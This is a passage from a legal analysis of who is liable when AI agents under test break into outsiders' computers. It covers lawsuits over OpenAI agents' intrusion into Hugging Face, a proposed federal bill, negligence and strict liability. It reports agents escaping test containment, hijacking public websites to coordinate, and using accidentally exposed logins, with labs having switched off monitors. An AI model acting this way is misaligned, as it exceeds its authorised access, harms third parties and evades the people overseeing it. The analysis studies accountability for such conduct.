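Applied strictly, the rule would usually help a lab, because if its engineers did not foresee the attack, the model would not be treated as knowing about it either. The result would change if the engineers had trained the model to break into strangers' computers, but the prosecution could then rely on the engineers' own intentions.

### When individual staff are exposed

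An engineer does not commit a crime merely by removing a safeguard. Her legal risk depends on what she expects the agent to do next. If she wants it to attack outsiders, a manager's order would not normally be a defence, and prosecutors could charge her along with the lab. Colleagues who know about the plan but play no part are much safer. According to Just Security, knowledge alone does not make someone an accomplice under American law, which requires conscious and culpable participation.

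The manager who signs the approval has taken part, so any dispute is likely to be about what he knew. If the form records that the last three runs entered outside systems through an unrepaired fault, his signature is good evidence that he knew the risk. It would not prove that he intended another intrusion, and a hacking charge would usually require that intent. A manager who signed without reading the form would usually be careless rather than wilfully blind.

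Warnings to executives have become more specific since the summer. On 9 September 2026, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about evidence that the company's agents had hijacked public websites to coordinate. He also quoted an OpenAI staff member who had told *Time* magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while" (Capitol Releases, 2026). He asked for a list of every incident in which agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation.

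Such a letter would make it very difficult for Altman to claim later that he did not know about the general risk, but it would not show that he knew about or wanted a particular intrusion. The staff member's remark is better evidence of what the company knew before July. However, the remark was made anonymously to a journalist, so a prosecutor would need the person's testimony or the records behind the remark.

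For a few offences, American courts can convict an executive who neither took part in the violation nor knew of it. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse. Inspectors had warned him about the conditions, and he had left the problem to subordinates. The executive must have had the power to prevent or correct the violation, and Tech Policy Press notes that he can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to do so. The doctrine applies mainly to food, drug and similar public-welfare laws with modest penalties, and does not extend to the hacking statute.

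Executives may still face civil claims. Florida's attorney general has sued Altman personally as well as OpenAI, according to Dickinson Wright.

### Whether the law should change

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, wants to make Ohm's replacement work by treating some AI systems as employees. If a company controls a system and benefits from what it does, the system's conduct would count as the company's. He would infer the company's state of mind from patterns in the system's harmful conduct. His approach has the advantage of using an established rule and would prevent companies from reducing their criminal liability by replacing workers with software.

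In Tech Policy Press, Darryl Slabe, a researcher on AI liability and former Australian policy adviser, calls this an elegant fix but objects that it ignores the quality of a company's precautions, so a lab that had done everything right would be as guilty as one that had done nothing. He also doubts that a pattern would be easy to prove, since investigating agents' behaviour is complex and expensive. This second objection is weaker for a test with tens of thousands of logged runs than for one unusual incident.

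In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, considers one way a company could be liable in civil claims for its AI system's misconduct. The law would first have to give AI systems duties towards other people, which it does not do now. A company would then be liable for misconduct its system committed while pursuing an assigned task. Similarly, a nightclub is liable if its bouncer handles a customer too roughly at the door, but not if he leaves his post to assault a romantic rival. Weil thinks OpenAI would probably be liable under this test, because its agents were pursuing the benchmark score it had set them.

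The distinction between an assigned goal and an agent's own goal could be hard to apply. OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round the limits of a task, so a court might have to decide whether an agent that did this was working for the company or following a habit of its own. The rule could also excuse a lab in the most alarming cases, when a model pursues a goal nobody gave it. Weil's preferred solution, strict liability in tort, would avoid this problem.

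The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* argues for making AI agents "legal actors", with duties but not necessarily rights, so that a court could find that an agent had broken the law. A rule like the one that makes employers liable for their employees' acts could then make the company liable for the agent's breach. For serious crimes, legislators would also have to decide what counts as an agent's guilty mind.

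*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), by Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale Law School, argues that the law should judge AI systems by objective standards instead of looking for an intention. It could, for instance, compare their behaviour with that of a reasonable person, or presume that they intend the foreseeable results of their actions. Responsibility would then fall on the people and companies that design and use them, and a lab could not lower the standard of care it owes by using an agent instead of a person. The paper's examples come mainly from civil law, where objective standards are common. Using this approach to convict a lab of hacking would mean convicting it without anyone's actual intention, and anyone arguing for that has to overcome the usual objection to punishing people who are not at fault.

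In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch seriously considered punishing the AI itself but rejected the idea. They argued that it could be coherent, since the law already punishes companies, which have no minds in the ordinary sense. Punishment might express condemnation of a serious harm for which no human was to blame, and it might give developers an incentive to prevent such harms. But it would require large changes to the law, including some form of legal personality for AI. They preferred modest extensions of the criminal law that applies to people, together with wider civil liability. Punishing a model also seems to add little in a test case, because deleting it would hurt the lab financially and a fine could do that directly.

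Others would still require human fault for a conviction. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reported that participants at a Congressional Internet Caucus panel in October warned against automatically assigning criminal intent to a developer because its agent had done something unlawful. Requiring fault protects careful researchers from the stigma of a conviction for an accident. However, it also means that a company can cause serious harm through poor organisation and commit no crime, so long as no individual had the necessary state of mind.

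Slabe's own proposal is meant to keep the fault requirement but apply it to the company instead of the individual. His offence would apply when an AI system caused harm above a threshold set by statute, including during a lab's internal use. The lab would be convicted unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. He describes this as essentially a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed. The reversal is easier to justify for tests than for many other activities, because the lab designs the test environment and keeps the logs. It still departs substantially from the usual rule that the prosecution must prove fault beyond reasonable doubt, and a lab with incomplete records could be convicted even if it had taken reasonable precautions.

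### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. The bill would fill part of the gap in American law. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports Hawley's principle from the hearing as "if you break it, you pay for it". The bill has separate rules for operators, who run agents, and developers, who make them.

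According to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, the operator's offence would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to anyone who knowingly runs an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. An agent has no state of mind, so a court would presumably look for recklessness in the operator. It is now hard to convict an engineer who restarts an evaluation knowing that the last agent escaped into a hospital's network. Under the bill, it could be enough that she knowingly started the agent and recklessly disregarded the danger.

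A developer that knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack would face criminal and civil liability for failing to implement reasonable safeguards against hacking. The words "had reason to know" go further than Hawley's newspaper article two days before the announcement, in which he wrote of charging companies that know their agents are capable of crime, MeriTalk reported. The announced standard resembles negligence, which is unusually low for an offence that could lead to prison.

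A lab running a hacking evaluation would almost always meet the knowledge condition, since it runs the test to find out whether the agent can hack, so the dispute would be over the safeguards. A court could hardly require the lab to keep every filter on during a hacking test, but it could ask whether the lab had checked that the test environment was offline, whether someone who could stop the run was watching, and whether the lab had removed protections that the test did not need. OpenAI would struggle with the last question, because it left out its standing instructions and the model that reviews risky actions. It would have a better answer about the package server's previously unknown flaw, since reasonable safeguards need not be perfect.

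The bill could also divide responsibility for a test between two companies. An external evaluator that ran the agent would probably be its operator, while the lab would remain its developer. In the first three Anthropic cases, if either company had blamed the other's mistake, it would have had to explain why it had not checked the connection itself.

State attorneys general and the federal Attorney General could ask a court to stop operators and developers from committing, attempting or conspiring to commit hacking offences. Murphy said the bill would force the heads of large AI companies to develop responsibly "or face prison time", but an executive's criminal liability would depend on how a court applied the new offences to people who neither built nor ran the agent.

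RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), a conservative opinion article, compares the bill to making carmakers pay when robbers use their cars to get away. The comparison has some force when a customer misuses a commercial model despite reasonable safeguards. It does not fit a lab's own test, in which the lab itself builds the model, sets the task and starts the run. The article also argues that heavy liability would slow American developers in their competition with China. Two Republican senators at the hearing, Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, also stressed the need to keep up with China. Liability might also lead labs to test less, or to avoid the difficult tests that reveal dangerous abilities, although they would then have less evidence that their safeguards were reasonable.

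*AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced the bill. It had not become law by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright wrote that no federal statute on liability for AI agents was in force. RedState called the bill unlikely to pass so late in the current Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027. If it has not passed by then, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Even if enacted, its criminal provisions could not apply to the 2026 incidents, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

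## Who can sue and on what grounds

A company whose computers an AI agent has entered during a test can sue the lab for negligence, which requires proof that the lab was careless but not that anyone meant the agent to break in. But American courts often refuse damages for negligence when the claimant lost money without suffering injury or property damage, and much of the cost of a break-in comes from investigating it. The hacking laws let victims recover that cost, but only if somebody at the lab had the necessary knowledge or intention. The victim of a careless test may therefore have no good claim for its main loss.

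As of the start of December 2026, no organisation whose systems the agents entered appears to have sued. A nonprofit and the state of California filed the two lawsuits that centre on the Hugging Face attack. Both lawsuits use California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The table lists the main grounds for suing in the United States.

| Ground | Who can sue | Fault the claimant must prove |
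|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Anyone to whom the lab owed a duty of care | Carelessness |
| CFAA, section 1030(g) | Anyone who suffers damage or loss from the violation | Intentional access, for the offences most relevant to a test |
| CDAFA, section 502(e) | The owner or lessee of the computer or data | Knowledge |
| Product liability | Anyone the product injures, including bystanders | None, but the product must be defective |
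| Abnormally dangerous activity | Anyone harmed by the danger | None |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Public prosecutors, or a private claimant that has lost money or property | Depends on the practice |
| Public nuisance | Public authorities, or a private claimant with a special injury | Usually carelessness or knowledge of the danger |
| Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | The Federal Trade Commission | None |

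### Negligence

The main dispute in a negligence claim over a test would be how much care a reasonable lab takes. Common industry practice does not settle this. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio. Most tugs had none, but the court still found the owner careless, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved.

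The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later turned the comparison into a formula. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose checking that a test environment is offline costs $20,000 in staff time, and an escape would cause $5 million of harm. If the chance of an escape is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is $500 and the lab can reasonably skip the check. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected harm is $50,000 and skipping the check is careless. Courts rarely calculate this precisely, but each known incident raises the standard of care because it raises the estimated chance of another.

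Known incidents also make harm more foreseeable. The claimant only has to show that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not exactly how the agent would cause it. OpenAI later called the July attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Any lab that has read that statement would struggle to argue that a later escape was unforeseeable. For the July attack, a claimant would rely on what OpenAI's staff had seen since May, and on the state's allegation that the company had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

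Kierans and colleagues, one of whom worked at Hugging Face, argue that voluntary standards can influence what a court considers reasonable. Their main example is the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. That framework is too general to settle how a lab should isolate a hacking agent, so a lab's own rules may be more useful to a claimant. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies. If so, the breach would be evidence of carelessness but not proof, since a company's rules can be stricter than the law.

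In American courts, a claimant could not use OpenAI's later improvements to prove negligence. According to Xinhua, these improvements include more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring. Courts exclude such evidence of negligence to avoid discouraging companies from making improvements. The exclusion generally does not cover a company's own findings about what went wrong.

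Courts can sometimes infer that a defendant was careless if the accident is of a kind that rarely happens without carelessness and the defendant controlled everything involved. A court could draw this inference about a lab that built the test environment and ran the agent, although evidence of a previously unknown software flaw would weaken it.

Even a claimant that proves carelessness may recover little. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court held that businesses near a leaking gas well could not sue in negligence for lost income alone. Hugging Face would face the same objection if it sued for its staff's time. It could argue that the agents damaged property when they altered a repository, but courts disagree about whether data is property, and the alteration never reached Hugging Face's products. The objection would not apply if an agent shut down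 a hospital's equipment and a patient died, because the family's claim would not be for financial loss alone.

### What California's AI law removes

Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, often called AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). Without the section, a lab could argue that the agent's own decision to attack a stranger broke the causal link between the lab's carelessness and the harm. American courts sometimes accept such an argument when an unforeseeable crime by another person comes between a careless act and an injury.

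The section preserves the lab's other defences, so the lab can still present evidence that something other than its agent caused the loss, that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was partly to blame. In the Anthropic and Meta cases, for example, a lab might blame the external evaluator that supplied the test environment. The claimant must still prove every element of the claim.

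A lab is not allowed to argue that the agent acted alone, but it is allowed to argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. The two arguments may be hard to separate, because evidence that the model behaved unpredictably would support both. A judge would have to decide which one the lab was really making.

The section also does not help a claimant prove that the lab knew about an intrusion. Where a hacking law requires knowledge, the claimant has to prove it, and a lab that denies knowing is disputing that claim rather than raising a defence about autonomy.

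### Civil claims under the hacking laws

Section 1030(g) of the CFAA lets a victim sue for compensation or an injunction. The victim must prove one of the offences, including the required state of mind, but only on the balance of probabilities. The violation must also have had one of several serious consequences, such as physical injury, a threat to public health or a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of investigating a large intrusion would easily meet the $5,000 threshold. Proving intent is much harder, for the same reasons as in a criminal case.

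The same subsection rules out claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software, so a victim cannot avoid the problem of intent by arguing that the lab trained its model badly.

California's CDAFA is more favorable to plaintiffs. It requires only that the defendant acted knowingly, not intentionally, sets no minimum loss, and covers the reasonable cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything. This includes work like Hugging Face's reconstruction of more than 17,000 events. The court can also award attorney's fees, and punitive damages if a wilful violation involved malice, fraud or oppression.

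The CDAFA treats a child's hacking as the conduct of the parent who has custody, but it has no similar rule for software. A lab's lawyers could argue that legislators knew how to make one party liable for another's hacking and did not do so for AI agents. This argument is only moderately strong, because the legislators who wrote the rule about parents were not thinking about AI agents.

### Product liability

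In most American states, a manufacturer is strictly liable for injuries caused by a defective product that it put on the market. Claimants already use strict liability against the makers of released chatbots. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of defective design and failure to warn, and Florida included strict liability in its June lawsuit over ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is a product, according to Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026), a report from a Florida federal court.

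A product liability claim over a test is weaker still, because testing a model does not put it on the market. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the experimental model in the July attack as "released". OpenAI's account contradicts this, and a claim could depend on which is right. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, was already on sale, but OpenAI ran it without the safeguards customers receive, so a court could find that the tested version was not the product OpenAI sold. Product liability also compensates mainly for injury and property damage, so it would not pay for most of Hugging Face's clean-up.

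The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that a company places on the market or puts into service after 9 December 2026, so a claimant could argue that it covers a model that a lab uses commercially but has not sold. Only individuals can claim, and only for losses such as injury, damage to private property and the loss of data they do not use for work. A person might qualify if an agent deleted their family photographs, but a company like Hugging Face would not.

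### Other claims outside the United States

The UK's Computer Misuse Act and Australia's Criminal Code create offences but give victims no right to sue. Victims have to sue under the general law, mainly for negligence or breach of confidence. English and Australian courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss.

People whose personal data an agent has copied may have a stronger claim under UK and EU data protection law. They can claim for distress as well as financial loss, and an organisation that has broken the rules avoids liability only if it proves it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. This burden of proof would help claimants when the lab holds all the logs. They must first show that the lab was legally responsible for handling the data, and it is uncertain whether a lab is responsible if none of its staff knew the agent had taken the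 data.

Since June 2025, individuals in Australia have been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy. The invasion must be intentional or reckless, so they could not sue a lab on this ground if it merely forgot to check a network connection.

The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have helped claimants obtain evidence and prove causation. It abandoned the proposal in early 2025, leaving most fault claims to each country's own law.

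### Why Hugging Face has not sued

Hugging Face would be the obvious claimant against OpenAI. In his article arguing for strict liability, Weil noted that the usual practical obstacles to a lawsuit were missing because OpenAI had identified itself, had described its decision to weaken the safeguards and could afford to pay.

*Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (California Political Review, 2026) reports that Hugging Face indicated it would not take legal action. Tyler Whitmer, who founded the nonprofit that sued instead, told *WIRED* that there were "structural reasons" for this. Nvidia, which supplies OpenAI with chips, had agreed to buy Hugging Face that month and would have commercial reasons to avoid a lawsuit against a major customer. This may help explain the decision, but Hugging Face has not publicly given it as a reason.

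Hugging Face could still change its mind and sue until about July 2028 under the CFAA, which gives victims two years, or until about July 2029 under the CDAFA, which gives them three. The owners of the five customer datasets that the agents accessed may have claims of their own.

### The nonprofit's suit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. LASST said that, as far as it knew, no AI agent had hacked it. It therefore could not sue directly under the CDAFA, which gives that right only to the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data. Instead, it sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets a claimant treat a breach of another law as an unlawful business practice.

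LASST accuses OpenAI of breaching the CDAFA in three ways: accessing Hugging Face's systems or causing access to them, taking or using data, and introducing malicious code. All three are breaches only if done knowingly. According to Lotz, LASST alleges that the agents acted "knowingly" and that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

Bot Mutiny reports that LASST supports its allegation about the agents by quoting one agent's description of the plan as "clearly infrastructure hacking". But a court would have to treat an agent's reasoning as OpenAI's own knowledge, and no American rule currently provides for that. LASST cites section 1714.46 to argue that OpenAI developed and deployed the AI and "is thus responsible". That conclusion does not follow, because the section removes a defence but does not attribute an agent's knowledge to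 its developer.

The allegation about employees fits the law better, but less public evidence supports it. LASST points to OpenAI's decisions to disable safeguards and to give agents tasks they could not solve as intended. These decisions suggest that OpenAI took a risk, but they do not show that anyone knew about the intrusion or deliberately avoided finding out.

LASST's other argument may be more promising. LASST claims that it is unfair in itself for OpenAI to leave other people to bear the harms of unsafe decisions, which it calls OpenAI's "insistence on externalizing the harms." California courts often judge unfairness by weighing a practice's harm against its usefulness, so LASST could win on this point without proving that anyone knew about the attack.

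LASST must first show that it has standing, the right to bring the case. The Unfair Competition Law requires a private claimant to have lost money or property because of the practice. LASST says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to explain the incident to regulators, civil society and the public, and that it gave three briefings. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff to counter a threat to its existing mission, though time spent preparing the lawsuit does not count. The decision helps LASST considerably, but OpenAI could answer that informing the public about dangerous technology is LASST's normal work.

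LASST wants an injunction against "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer without authorisation, including through agents. It does not seek damages (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*), and private claimants cannot get them under the Unfair Competition Law. The injunction would have done little to prevent the July attack if OpenAI's staff really did not know about it. An order requiring particular precautions would do more, and *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* (The Pulse of NH) reports that LASST also wants changes to development practices it considers unsafe. To show that another escape is likely, LASST cites incidents disclosed later, including an attack on RubyGems in May and the access to Australian government websites.

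OpenAI called the attack a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit", but its public statement contained no legal argument. Whitmer believes his theory would apply equally to other AI companies' incidents. If he is right, a ruling for LASST would matter to every lab that runs hacking tests in California.

### California's suit

A public prosecutor can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law without having lost anything, so the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, does not have LASST's problem with standing. His complaint of 16 November 2026 makes two claims under different laws.

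The state alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about safety and by allowing its agents to access other people's systems unlawfully. According to the complaint, OpenAI claimed to monitor its models robustly and to test them in secure environments. The allegation about these statements is probably the easiest part of the case to prove, because the state only has to show that they were likely to deceive the public, not that anybody relied on them or that OpenAI knew about an intrusion.

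Much will depend on OpenAI's exact words. A promise to take safety seriously is too vague to be false, but the state could check a claim of constant oversight against the company's logs. The gaps in monitoring that OpenAI has already admitted would help the state show that such a claim was false. The allegation about unlawful access is harder to prove if the state relies on the CDAFA, because the state, like LASST, would have to prove knowledge.

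The second claim is public nuisance, which means a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the community shares. According to IBTimes UK, the state says that the harm unsafe tests could do to companies, public bodies and internet users outweighs their value to society. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's testing threatens any computer connected to the internet. This allegation matters because an attack on one company's servers does not obviously interfere with a shared right.

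Courts disagree about how broadly public nuisance law applies. In 2017, a California appeal court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for homes although they knew it was dangerous. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a similar claim against an opioid manufacturer. The California decision favours Bonta and may explain why he stresses that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous". But that decision concerned a hazard already present in many homes, while much of the danger in this case lies in future tests.

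California is seeking civil penalties and court orders to end the alleged unlawful practices and remove the nuisance. It also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the violations. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the suit would force the company to introduce monitoring systems and secure test environments.

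The lawsuit may also produce new evidence, because the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce documents and can question its employees under oath. Bonta accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

OpenAI says that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the leading labs have recognised, according to CBS News. It also says that it has dealt constructively with the Attorney General's office. Being singled out is a weak legal defence, because a company can be liable under the Unfair Competition Law even if its competitors break it too. The claim that other labs recognised the problem could support an argument that OpenAI's precautions were normal for the industry. It could also hurt OpenAI, because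 the attack was easier to foresee if every major lab had identified the problem before July.

IBTimes UK reported on 17 November that no court had ruled on California's allegations. No ruling in that case or LASST's had become public by the start of December.

### Suits to stop development

Other claimants are using the same grounds to seek much broader orders. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business. The nonprofits want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). They cite escapes from test environments and warnings from the companies' own executives.

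The practices the nonprofits call unlawful include developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. A practice normally counts as unlawful only if it breaks some other law, and no statute bans either activity outright, so the nonprofits may have to rely on unfairness or nuisance. They would also have to persuade the judge that a court should decide a question this large, which legislators have so far avoided.

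Florida's lawsuit mainly concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, but in September the state also asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Hindustan Times article *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

### The Federal Trade Commission

In September 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over potential harm to consumers. Section 5 of the FTC Act lets the agency act against unfair or deceptive practices without proving intent. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, so the FTC could examine the same kind of safety claims that California is challenging.

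The FTC can treat a practice as unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. A person whose data sits on another company's server cannot prevent a lab's agent from taking it. But the FTC would have to show that the injury was substantial, which is uncertain for an attack that reached five customer datasets, and a lab would argue that testing dangerous models benefits everyone.

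The FTC has long treated careless data security as an unfair practice, and an appeal court upheld its power to do so in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015). The FTC's cases usually concerned companies that failed to protect their own customers' data. A lab whose agents take strangers' data has arguably done something worse, but the FTC would be applying the rule to new facts. It would also need to write a precise order. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeal court threw out an order to maintain reasonable data security because it did not specify what the company had to do. LASST's proposed ban on "unlawful or unfair business practices" has the same defect.

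### Whether careful labs should pay

American courts impose strict liability for a few abnormally dangerous activities. They mainly consider whether the activity remains highly dangerous even when people take reasonable care, and whether it is uncommon. Many also consider where it takes place and how valuable it is to the community. No court is known to have applied this rule to an AI test.

Gabriel Weil argues that developing the most advanced AI should carry strict liability, as blasting, crop dusting and keeping wild animals do. His first reason is that the alternatives are weak. Neither employers' liability nor the CFAA covers an agent's unplanned break-in, so a claimant could rely only on negligence. The claimant would then have to establish what reasonable care means in a field where developers cannot verify that a model will behave as intended. The defendant also holds most of the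 evidence.

Weil did not think OpenAI's main precautions were obviously careless. The company had written rules against such conduct, trained its models to follow them and isolated the test environment. He takes the attack as a sign that substantial danger remains despite reasonable care. He also notes that most AI regulation applies only once a company releases a model. Strict liability would also cover internal testing, and would leave each lab to find the cheapest way to reduce the risk.

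Weil wrote in July, before OpenAI disclosed the warnings it had received between May and early July. Those disclosures make negligence easier to prove and make the attack a weaker example of a danger that care cannot remove. If OpenAI could have prevented the attack by keeping the compromised server offline, or by leaving on the protections that the test did not require it to turn off, ordinary negligence law could deal with it. His argument is stronger for a future case where a lab takes every known precaution and an agent still escapes.

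The existing rule also generally covers only injury and physical damage to property, so it would have to change before it could help a victim like Hugging Face. The rule is narrower outside the United States. English law imposes strict liability for some dangerous things that escape from land, but only for damage to other people's land. Australia's High Court abolished that rule in 1994 and left such cases to negligence law.

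Supporters of negligence can argue that it rewards labs for being careful. Under strict liability, a lab that spends heavily on isolating its tests pays as much for a given accident as one that does not, although it should have fewer accidents. Strict liability might also discourage labs from running difficult tests. Weil's version partly meets this objection because it covers development as a whole, so a lab that skipped a test and released a dangerous model would be liable for any harm it later caused. A rule limited to testing accidents would give labs a much stronger reason not to test.

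The most serious weakness of negligence law is that it doesn't account for how often a lab takes a risk. If each test is reasonable on its own, the lab pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, whether it runs ten tests or ten thousand. Strangers bear that cost, although they have no say in how many tests the lab runs and get none of the profit.

Bills in New York (S8833) and Rhode Island (H8052) would move towards strict liability. Weil describes their common principle as being that somebody should be liable when an AI system does something that would be a civil wrong if a human did it. If neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended the conduct or was careless about it, the developer would pay, however careful it was. A lab testing its own model is both developer and user, so it would have to pay either way.

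This principle works less well when an external evaluator runs the test. If the evaluator's carelessness relieves the developer of strict liability, the victim may have to sue a small firm that cannot pay, or first prove which company made the mistake. In the Meta case, the lab and the victim could end up disputing how Irregular had configured a network the victim had never seen.

New York's bill would probably matter more because many potential victims are in the state, including Hugging Face, which is headquartered there. The objection is that New York legislators would be setting liability for tests that take place mostly in California. The problem with Rhode Island's bill is its limited reach. No major lab is based in the state, so the law would mainly help local victims, and a court elsewhere might apply another state's law.

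## Whose permission makes a test lawful

Breaking into a computer system is lawful only if its owner, or someone else entitled to control access to it, has agreed, or if a law allows it. The European Union's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems defines conduct "without right" in roughly these terms. Similarly, under section 17 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act, access is unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control it and has no consent from anyone who is.

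A lab can therefore approve attacks on its own machines but not on anyone else's. An internal form approving an attack on a stranger's server would not make the attack lawful, and it would help a prosecutor prove that the signer knew whose server it was. The prompts in the first three Anthropic cases did not count as permission either, because the systems' owners had not agreed to anything.

### Who can agree to an attack

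A system may have several owners. Suppose a bank lets a lab's agent attack its website, which runs on computers rented from a cloud provider. The bank can permit attacks on its own software and accounts, but the provider controls the computers, which other customers may share. Large cloud providers publish rules on the tests their customers may run, and they commonly forbid attempts to overload a service. These rules also apply to the lab when it rents computers for its own test environment.

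A user's permission may not be enough if the operator of the service objects. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company broke the CFAA by continuing to enter its customers' Facebook accounts after Facebook had sent it a letter telling it to stop, even though the customers had given permission. The agents that attacked Hugging Face lacked even the users' permission, because they used login details that people had exposed by accident, and accidentally exposing a password does not give others permission to use it.

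The person who signs must also have the authority to bind the owner. A bank's website manager, for example, may know the site well but have no authority to let outsiders attack it.

### How human testers get permission

Organisations have long hired penetration testers, who attack them to find weaknesses. Before the work starts, the two sides normally sign rules of engagement. These name the targets and the testers, list the permitted and forbidden methods, set dates and hours, and give contacts who can confirm the arrangement. For an AI agent, the targets would be particular internet addresses and accounts. The rules should also identify the model and the staff who can stop it.

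Testers can face criminal charges when the owner's agreement is in doubt, as happened in Iowa. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020), the state's court administration hired the security firm Coalfire Labs to test its computers and buildings. The contract allowed the testers to impersonate staff and enter restricted areas, but not to force doors open or interfere with alarms.

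In the early hours of 11 September 2019, two Coalfire employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, found an unlocked door at the Dallas County courthouse. They closed it so that it locked, then opened it by slipping a plastic cutting board through the crack. When an alarm sounded, they waited for the police and showed them a letter listing state officials who could vouch for them.

The sheriff's deputies spoke to some of those officials and seemed satisfied. Then Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived. He thought using a tool on the door counted as forcing it, and he accused the men of trying to turn off the alarm, which Coalfire denied. One official named in the letter did not answer the phone, and another said he did not believe the men had permission for physical intrusions. The sheriff's office held the men for nearly 24 hours on charges of burglary and possessing burglary tools.

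Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, later said the firm had assumed the court system controlled the building, but ownership was split between the state and the county. The Associated Press (2019) reported that information technology employees of the state's judicial branch had made the contract. It was doubtful whether state employees could authorize a break-in at a county courthouse.

The two sides also disagreed about what the contract allowed. Two former federal prosecutors investigated and found "disagreements and confusion", according to KGLO's *New rules for cybersecurity tests after controversial courthouse break-ins*. Court officials said they had not expected tests outside business hours. De Mercurio and Wynn (2026), in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County*, maintain that the client specifically asked for covert entry after hours. The number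 of buildings is also unclear. The joint statement refers to five authorised locations, while the *Statement of Facts* (2026), a court filing for the testers, describes a request to test three of five.

Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass and dropped them in January 2020. The testers sued for wrongful arrest and defamation, and the county settled in January 2026 for $600,000, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *County Pays $600,000 To Pentesters It Arrested For Assessing Courthouse Security*. The settlement was not a court ruling and did not decide whether the state could authorise entry to a county building, though the testers say it confirms that their work was authorised.

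An honest mistake about the signer's authority will usually defeat a hacking charge. The UK and Australian offences require the engineer to know that the access is unauthorised, and an engineer who reasonably believes that the right person has signed does not know this. California's law may be stricter, because the word "knowingly" in section 502(c)(7) clearly applies to the access but perhaps not to the lack of permission. In any country, the real owner could still sue for negligence if the lab should have checked who owned the system.

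### When an agent leaves the agreed scope

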